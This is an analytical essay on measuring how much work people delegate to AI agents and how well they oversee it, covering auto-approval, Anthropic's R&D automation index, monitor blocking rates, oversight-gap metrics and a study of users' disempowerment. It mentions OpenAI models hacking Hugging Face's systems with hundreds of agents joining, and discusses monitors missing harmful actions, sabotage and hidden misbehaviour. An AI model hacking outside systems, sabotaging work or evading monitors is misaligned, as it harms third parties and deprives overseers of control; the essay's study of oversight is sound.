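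Different definitions may explain much of the disagreement. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes starting at one, so its one-minute median is the lowest possible. It also includes time the agent spent waiting. Jellyfish Research describes one agent that "ran" for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that did little except check something every ten minutes.

The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* publishes the exact rule and code it uses to time requests in a shared pool of Claude and Codex logs. The measured time runs from the user's message to the agent's final response and includes waits for tools. If every company applied a single rule like this, their figures would at least be comparable.

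Turn length would still be a poor measure of delegation over several years, because faster models do the same work in less time. Anthropic sells a version of one model that writes 2.5 times as fast as the standard version. If writing speed were the only limit, a one-hour turn would shrink to 24 minutes with no change in what the user had delegated. Splitting a long job among several agents working in parallel can also shorten the turn.

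In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's researchers (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) accounted for parallel work by adding up the time that each person's Codex agents were active in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and it had grown by 88% since early April. Outside the company, the 99th percentile was much lower and grew by about 25% among users in organisations and 50% among individuals.

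Total running time also shows how little attention a person can give to each hour of agent work. Someone with 71 agent-hours a day who did nothing but watch for eight hours would have less than seven minutes for each one. Few people outside OpenAI are in that position, since about two thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. As The Next Web points out, all these figures come from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting Codex.

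### Two explanations for rising auto-approval

Experienced users may rely on auto-approval because they have stopped paying attention, tired of reading requests after hundreds turned out to be harmless. Anthropic favours another explanation, that users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Its main evidence is that experienced users interrupt more often, since people who had stopped watching would presumably interrupt less.

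That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic counts interruptions per turn rather than per minute of work. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and the user interrupts 5% of them, while an experienced user's turns last three minutes and the user interrupts 9%. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn but 40% less often per minute of Claude's work (once every 33 minutes, compared with once every 20 for the new user).

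Users also often interrupt agents for reasons other than stopping a dangerous action. In Anthropic's sample, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, though this accounts for only 0.1% of all agent steps. Those users rejected a plan before the agent had changed any code, which is closer to refusing approval than to monitoring.

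In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Over roughly the same months, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%, so people handed over more of the writing without interrupting noticeably less. They also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. A model labelled these messages, and in tests its labels matched those of human raters 79% of the time on whether a message was a complaint. Even allowing for labelling errors, many users were clearly still checking the results.

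Claude's own questions are another check on its work. According to Anthropic, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found instead that people interrupt Claude more often than it asks questions, which it did in only about 3% of turns. They appear to count only questions that Claude asks through a dedicated feature, so they may miss questions in its ordinary replies.

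People seem to check what agents do along the way less carefully than they check the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, as Anthropic's explanation predicts. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and so did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A careful code review can miss an agent deleting data or reading a password, because these actions may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

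If people approve many requests without close review, as these answers suggest, turning the requests off removes less oversight than the rise from 20% to 40% implies. However, Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to review requests less closely and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This is little evidence that users replace step-by-step approval with something equally careful. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The sample is small and not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, also suggests that supervision varies from day to day, because time pressure, fatigue, trust and the apparent risk of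 the task affect how closely people monitor an agent.

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives some support to the more favourable explanation. Anthropic estimates that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took around 10 actions after each prompt on average, and about 16 when it also made most of the planning decisions.

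Users who appeared to be experts at the task set off about 12 actions with each prompt, compared with five for novices, and their sessions were about twice as likely to end in verified success. The people who delegated the most per prompt were often those best able to judge the result, which suggests that carelessness is not the main reason for delegating. But Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so the ratings may reflect how well a session went as well as what the user knew beforehand.

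The following measurements, taken for the same users before and after they turned on auto-approval, would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Measurement | If users have stopped paying attention | If users now monitor and step in |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unwanted actions that the user stops or reverses | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Time from an agent's mistake to the user's reaction | Grows longer | Stays short |
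| Time that users spend looking at the agent's activity | Falls | Stays level, or moves to the riskier steps |

A count of how often people interrupt agents can't show whether people are watching less closely, because the count also falls when agents make fewer mistakes. Researchers could separate the two causes by planting harmless mistakes at a constant rate, with users' consent, and recording how many the users catch. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice.

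### Agents that other companies build

Because Claude Code is one product used mostly for programming, Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to run their own agents on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as sending an email or looking up a record. Claude rated each call in context. By its ratings, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% involved a human in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible.

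When Anthropic's researchers checked these ratings by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the records, and at least about 27% of calls had none visible. A customer's staff may still have checked some of those calls later, in ways Anthropic cannot observe.

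Humans were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. A person can easily approve a one-line code edit, while they are unlikely to approve every step of writing a compiler. Overall human involvement could therefore fall because people give agents harder tasks, even if they supervise each kind of task as closely as before.

The 0.8% figure also needs care because it is a share of calls, and agents make many calls in one job. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. They are probably not spread evenly, since nearly half of the sample was software work, where an agent can edit many files without taking an irreversible action such as sending an email. Still, the share of jobs with an irreversible step must be higher than the share of calls unless those steps cluster in the same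 jobs. Anthropic cannot measure the share of jobs because its API records do not link calls from the same job. It also cannot always tell real actions from tests. For example, Claude rated automated cryptocurrency trading 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic does not know whether the trades went through.

Time and approval figures also don't measure what an agent has access to. An agent with a debit card can do more harm in a 45-second turn than one without it can do in an hour. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examined posts by people who use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and found that they kept giving it access to more of their devices and accounts. One user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

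Anthropic's two studies of Claude Code and OpenAI's running times for Codex cover only interactive use, so they leave out the least supervised agents, which a script starts on a schedule. Anthropic describes the excluded use as a substantial share of activity. If users moved routine jobs to overnight scripts, measured auto-approval and turn length could both fall even though agents were working alone more.

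### How newcomers lower the average

A fast-growing product attracts many beginners, who approve more actions by hand, and this can hide a rise in auto-approval among everyone else. Suppose a product has 100 experienced users who run 40% of their sessions on auto-approval. A year later their rate has risen to 45%, but 200 newcomers have joined at 20%. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the new average is

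(100 × 45% + 200 × 20%) / 300 = 28%

The average has fallen by 12 percentage points, although nobody has become more cautious. If each person runs one session a day, auto-approved sessions have risen from 40 to 85 a day. An analyst who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that people were taking back control.

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic says this may be one reason the longest turns became shorter, along with people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays. If the newcomers doubled the number of turns but never let Claude run for long, the length exceeded by one in a thousand of all turns would be the length exceeded by two in a thousand of the earlier users' turns, which is shorter. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so a changing mix of users could affect its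 averages too. The mix matters because people's habits differ so much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%.

A company could correct for this by tracking fixed groups of users. It could report the auto-approval rate every few months for the same people, those who started using its agent in October 2025, then do the same for those who started in January. In the example, the experienced group's rate would correctly show a rise from 40% to 45%. Comparing each group's first month would also show whether newcomers started with more trust than earlier ones did, or whether the company had changed the default settings.

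Even in a fixed group, the average can be distorted when people leave. If half of a group of 100 use auto-approval in 10% of sessions and half in 50%, the average is 30%. If 30 of the cautious users then quit, the average among those who remain rises to 39%, though nobody's behaviour has changed. The company should compare only people who were active on both dates, and report separately on those who left. Anthropic's curve of auto-approval by experience could be distorted in the same way, because only people who kept using Claude Code reached 750 sessions.

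The company would also need to publish the total number of auto-approved sessions, since rates for fixed groups don't show how much unsupervised work agents do overall.

### What agents can do and what people let them do

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more independence than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". It argues this partly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly between October and January instead of jumping with each new model, as they might have if ability were the only limit. Jellyfish Research did find a jump in spring 2026, when the longest turns with a new model, Opus 4.7, passed 150 minutes soon after its release, then settled near 90 minutes. The later figure was within the previous model's range, so the jump may have come mostly from people trying out the new model.

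Anthropic also compares the length of Claude Code turns with an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure is the time a person would need, whereas turn length is the time the agent takes. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains seven hours of human work, which is more than METR's figure.

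Estimates of how long a person would need for the tasks that users hand over make a fairer comparison. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it at least one task worth over an hour of human time. Among individual users, 80.6% gave it a task worth over half an hour, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The share of individual users who asked for something worth more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year, according to Johnston and colleagues. The longest requests are therefore approaching the limit of what models can do, which by 2026 had reached about 12 hours on METR's test. But a single large request is enough for a user to be counted, so these figures show little about typical use. They also don't show whether Codex succeeded.

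Sensible caution probably explains some of the gap. Most people would not leave a model that succeeds half the time in a test alone with a customer database. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of those who answered wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. Delegation could therefore rise sharply without a new model, for example if a software update added a reliable undo function or made auto-approval the default.

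## How much AI research is done by AI

Running times and approval settings show how freely agents act, but not how much of a whole job they do. A few AI companies now publish estimates of that share for one job, their own research and development (R&D). A transfer of work to AI should be visible there earlier than almost anywhere else, partly because AI use is unusually heavy. Anthropic's agents work several hours for every hour its employees do, and Claude writes most of the code the company merges. Researchers also do nearly everything on a computer, so code repositories, chat channels and computing bills record the work in detail.

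An AI model that helps its developers work faster may help them build a better model, which then speeds up their work further. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor with little or no human involvement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if AI companies came to need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities.

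Public tests of AI models are a poor substitute for evidence from inside AI companies. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Anthropic points out that such benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. But the internal evidence comes from firms that sell the systems. Their research is also easier to hand over to AI than most work, because it is digital and much of it is quick to check, so a high share of AI research done by AI is weak evidence of how much AI does in nursing or construction.

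### Epoch AI's automation levels

Economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, but the US government's task list, O*NET, is too coarse for AI research. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers operations and includes watching training runs for faults, keeping clusters of chips working and keeping the service to customers stable.

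Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale and labels the levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below applies these levels to an invented task, finding out why a training run has slowed down.

| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | Helps with the odd lookup or idea, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
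| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI plots the logs, and the engineer makes the diagnosis |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI tests three causes that the engineer suggested, and the engineer picks a repair |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds the fault and writes a repair, and the engineer approves it |
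| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the slowdown and repairs it, and the engineer may read about it later |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for delegation. At AL3 a person still makes the decisions along the way, while at AL4 the person mostly accepts, corrects or rejects what the AI has done. The scale doesn't measure how well people supervise. The work would be rated AL4 whether an engineer studied the repair for an hour or approved it at a glance.

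Epoch AI based its ratings on its own judgement and calls them quite subjective. The task list may also become outdated. For example, people write memos to summarise results for colleagues, but AI systems might share results in another way, and the task would then disappear without being automated. Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways completely unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

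### Anthropic's research automation index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It accompanied three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. The company used its own models to make the ratings, according to its post on measuring the pace of AI development.

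Claude "led" (AL4) less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26%, so roughly 64% of the work was at AL3. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, as if that were a separate figure.

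No work is at AL5 partly because the level is strictly defined. Epoch AI's top level allows "little or no" human involvement in a single task. In Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, the AI has to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution without anyone's help. An agent that reruns failed tests overnight without anyone checking it might reach the top level under Epoch AI's definition but not Anthropic's.

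The 26% figure is sensitive to the rater's judgement because so much work is rated AL3, just below the threshold. If a slightly more generous rater moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, Claude's share would rise from 26% to about 32% with no change in the work. A newer version of Claude might well rate differently from an older one, as happened in the Anthropic Economic Index. The gap there was four percentage points, which is too small to explain a rise from 1% to 26% but could hide or exaggerate the change from one quarter to the next.

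Anthropic acknowledges that using Claude to rate Claude's contribution carries a further risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rater that works from documents may credit Claude with an idea that a researcher typed into the prompt. Records may also omit some work, such as a conversation in which two managers settle a research priority. If undocumented work is mostly human judgement, an index built from documents overstates AI's part. Anthropic could test for both problems by asking staff to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It could also have each new rater rescore the February records to show how much of any change came from the rater.

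The quarter of the work that Claude leads is probably not representative of the whole. In interviews for Anthropic's research on societal impacts, engineers said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring. Most kept design decisions and matters of taste for themselves, though what they kept was changing as models improved. If staff still choose this way, the AL4 share could rise a lot before it included the decisions that steer the research.

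How fast it will climb is also unclear. In November the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures, 1% and 26%, reaches 90% near the end of 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches 90% around February 2027. Neither projection covers AL5, since Claude could lead nearly all the work while people still approved it.

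### The same ratings with different weights

Any such index has to combine ratings of very unequal tasks into one percentage. The invented team below has ten tasks, measured in the hours a person would need to do them without AI.

| Task | Rating | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a broken test | AL4 | 1 |
| Update a software library | AL4 | 2 |
| Plot last night's results | AL4 | 2 |
| Write scripts to clean a dataset | AL4 | 5 |
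| Build a new benchmark | AL3 | 20 |
| Find out why a training run is slow | AL3 | 15 |
| Compare ten small models | AL3 | 15 |
| Write up the findings | AL3 | 10 |
| Divide computing power among projects | AL2 | 10 |
| Choose the next research direction | AL1 | 20 |

AI leads four of the ten tasks (40%), but those four take only 10 of the 100 hours (10%). Tasks at AL3 or above make up 80% of the tasks and 70% of the hours. A reader who is told only that AI leads a given percentage of "R&D work" can't tell whether that is a percentage of tasks or of hours.

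Counting tasks also makes the result depend on where one task ends and the next begins. If the data-cleaning job appeared in the records as five one-hour scripts, AI would lead 8 of 14 tasks, or 57%. Weighting by hours avoids this problem but requires estimating how long a person would have needed. Using the hours staff actually spent would be easier but would greatly understate AI's share. If supervising the four AI-led tasks took one hour in all, and the other tasks still took 90, the AI-led share would be about 1%.

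Neither method reflects how much depends on a task. Choosing the research direction accounts for one task in ten and a fifth of the hours, but it determines most of what the team does afterwards. An index meant to measure human influence would report such decisions separately, so that many repaired tests could not outweigh them.

### What the monitoring figures cover

Anthropic released figures on supervision along with the index. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. Over the month the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 in total.

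A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore review about one in every one to two million transcripts this way. Staff see much more of the agents' work when they use it, but then they mainly check whether the result is good.

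The blocking rate depends on both how often the agents do something harmful and how often the monitor detects it, so a low rate does not show that the agents behave well. Suppose 20,000 of a billion decisions are harmful and the monitor blocks them all, along with about 1,300 harmless ones. It blocks about one in 47,000 decisions. Now suppose 100,000 are harmful and the monitor catches 21% of them, with no false alarms. It again blocks about one in 47,000, but 79,000 harmful decisions go ahead. As with users' interruptions, planted test cases would distinguish these two cases.

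The blocking rate also doesn't show how serious the blocked actions were, since an attempt to delete a temporary file and an attempt to copy a secret model each count once. Harm can come from one rare episode involving many agents. Ghaffary mentions that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation of that attack found that about 700 agents had joined it. Anthropic says its monitoring is also designed to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but a blocking rate for single decisions can't show whether the monitoring does this.

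Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its R&D computing power went to safety work in one week of July, or about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research. It calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs human expertise more than computing. Safety work could fall behind even if its share stayed stable, for example if the other 94% produced a model that was much harder to supervise.

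### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues proposed a broader set of measurements six months before Anthropic's index appeared. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that people and their tools achieve:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

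In a hypothetical company, agents make 1,000 changes a week, of which 100 need careful human review. Engineers review 80 of those, leaving a gap of 20. A year later, the agents make 3,000 changes a week, 300 need review, and engineers review 160. Oversight has doubled, but the gap has grown sevenfold to 140. Real demand for oversight is much harder to count, and Chan and colleagues concentrate on whether it rises or falls. They also treat capacity for oversight as a separate quantity, because a company may have the staff and tools to check its agents but decide not to spend the time or money.

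Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It may give researchers more time for checking, and agents leave far more detailed logs than people do, which makes continuous monitoring practical. But agents also produce more work to check. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors, and Anthropic found in interviews that some of its engineers' skills were already getting less practice.

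The 14 metrics fall into four groups.

| Group | Metric | What a company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI research tests | How well models do tasks such as replicating papers |
| Experiments | Comparison with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
| Experiments | Oversight red-teaming | Share of planted sabotage attempts that its checks catch |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How readily models cheat, deceive or sabotage |
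| Experiments | Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and productivity gains |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research, training and releases |
| Operations | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight |
| Operations | Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI output with defects, by how closely people checked it |
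| Operations | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| Organisation | Use of computing power | How it is divided among research activities |
| Organisation | Capital share | Computing as a percentage of R&D spending |
| Organisation | Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval |

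Anthropic's index measures how much work is automated, but its supervision figures only partly show how well that work is overseen. The blocking rate is not a count of subversion incidents, because a blocked action may have been an honest mistake. The most useful missing figure is the red-teaming result, which would show how many bad actions are not blocked.

The metric on high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring decisions rather than tasks. Each time the company sets its research agenda, starts a major training run or releases a model, it would survey those involved about how they used AI and how much oversight they exercised over it. The company would have to agree on which decisions count. Self-reports are weak evidence here, since a manager who always follows Claude may still describe its role as advisory. The company could get better evidence by recording the manager's own view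 before the AI gives its recommendation, then tracking how often the final decision matched each. Frequent agreement with the AI could still mean either that it gives good advice or that nobody dares to overrule it.

Automatic time-tracking software could measure how long researchers spend checking AI's work, if the company can resolve the privacy problems. The company also needs to compare those hours with how much work AI produces. If weekly checking time rises from 10 to 15 hours while output triples, a chart of hours shows oversight growing even though each piece of work gets, on average, half as much checking time as before.

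Capital share is easier to calculate but more ambiguous. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 75%. If a larger training run raises its computing bill to $5 billion, the share rises to 83%, even if every researcher does the same work. Cheaper chips would lower the share while automation continued. Knowing how the company divides its computing power helps to interpret the share, because automation should increase the portion used to run models for the company's own researchers.

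Permission lists record which actions AI systems may take alone and which need human approval or review. A list might let an agent start any experiment costing less than $1,000, and a later version might raise the limit to $100,000. That change would record the company's decision to give agents more authority, whereas the use of auto-approval reflects the habits of ordinary users. The lists don't show how often agents use their permissions, or whether the person approving larger experiments reads the proposals. Chan and colleagues still rank them among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, along with the high-stakes decisions and researchers' time.

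Companies may not want competitors or the public to see some of this information. Chan and colleagues therefore advise governments to set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the use of computing power and capital share. Totals could hide one company that had delegated far more than the rest, so the officials receiving the reports would need to see each company's figures. Outside researchers could meanwhile estimate headcount and computing use from public sources.

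### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own measurements in the same month as Anthropic, but reported a milestone instead of a percentage. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI reports strong progress towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

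Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports a more informative figure from the same company. More than half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This figure can't be converted to Anthropic's scale. At AL4, a person supervises and corrects the AI, so a task with one or two interventions could still count as led by AI, while one with constant interventions would be AL3 or lower. The figure also excludes failed tasks, where a person may have had to take over completely.

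A percentage is more useful than a milestone for tracking delegation, because once a company passes a milestone there is nothing to record until the next one. The share of long tasks that need intervention could be tracked for years, if OpenAI kept its definition of a task unchanged as its agents took on harder work.

### Whether research has become faster

For most of 2026 there was little evidence that this delegation made research much faster. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used its models, but in May a review by METR (2026) concluded that the results were weak evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

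Stronger evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

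The doubling is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. An earlier estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the difference is not evidence that research sped up in the meantime.

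Staff perceive a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even accurate ones could be compatible with a mere doubling of progress. If AI speeds up tasks that used to take a share p of researchers' time by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then

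overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes tasks that fill half of research time 12 times faster, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.8. Even if those tasks took no time, research would only double in speed. The same reasoning came up in the discussion of an essay in which Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researchers' gains from Anthropic's code output. If coding took half of the time and research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could not have more than doubled. It rose eightfold, so either coding used to take far more than half of the time, or engineers now write a lot of code that they would not have thought worth the effort before. Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The formula also ignores any improvement in the quality of ideas.

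The timing also suggests that research speed is a poor guide to how much work AI leads. The faster progress began in October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff also told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though likely to grow soon. A company can evidently get much of the benefit at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

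Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he promises a report with the company's own analysis. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a sample of the index's work records and publish how often their ratings matched Claude's, without disclosing anything about the research.

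## Evidence on whether people still make the decisions

An engineer who always picks the repair that Claude recommends still formally makes the decision, and no count of tasks or commits shows whether the engineer would have chosen differently alone. Researchers have come closer to answering this by analysing what people ask a chatbot to decide, testing how AI advice affects people's judgement, and measuring how well doctors work without AI after getting used to it. Official records also show where the US government uses AI and how many European workers have software managing them.

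### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for the potential for "situational disempowerment". They define people as disempowered in this sense to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not true to their own values, or act against those values.

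| Form | How it could happen in the forest example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude leads the person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The person cares about the forest but, under pressure from Claude, comes to put the economy first | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Action distortion | Claude drafts a public comment that misstates the person's view, and the person submits it | 1 in 6,000 conversations |

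Anthropic's summary of the study reports mild cases of each form in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Action distortion is the form closest to delegating decisions. A mild case is a user asking "should I send this now?", and a severe case is a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. With only four levels, this is a loose standard, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones. Small errors also matter a lot when the thing measured is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076% reported for reality distortion.

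The study provides little evidence about delegation at work because its rating scale defines help with technical or low-stakes tasks as harmless. Conversations about software made up around 40% of all use, but under 1% of them had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

These are rates of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued or what happened next. Sharma and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a patient depends on a doctor's knowledge and prescriptions, but that dependence harms the patient only if the doctor acts against their interests. Similarly, a user who asks Claude for a break-up message and sends it word for word may have said exactly what they meant.

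The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief (reality distortion) or regretted sending a message Claude had written (action distortion). They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these figures minimums, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. But the true rates could be lower if the classifier raised more than a few false alarms.

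Even an exact count would not measure influence over society, because this definition treats people as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their values, however little their actions can change. A worker who correctly sees that AI has made his vote and labour worthless, and who lives by his values, would not count as disempowered. Sharma and colleagues accept that the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues is a more permanent and structural loss.

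### The trend and the thumbs-up

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about sensitive subjects such as relationships became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects.

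The increase followed the release of two new Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, so the release alone probably doesn't explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have raised the rate by giving people fewer errors to complain about. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations have the potential for disempowerment and 40 are complaints about basic errors. If the complaints fall to 20, only 80 rated conversations remain, and the share with that potential rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though nobody relies on Claude more than before.

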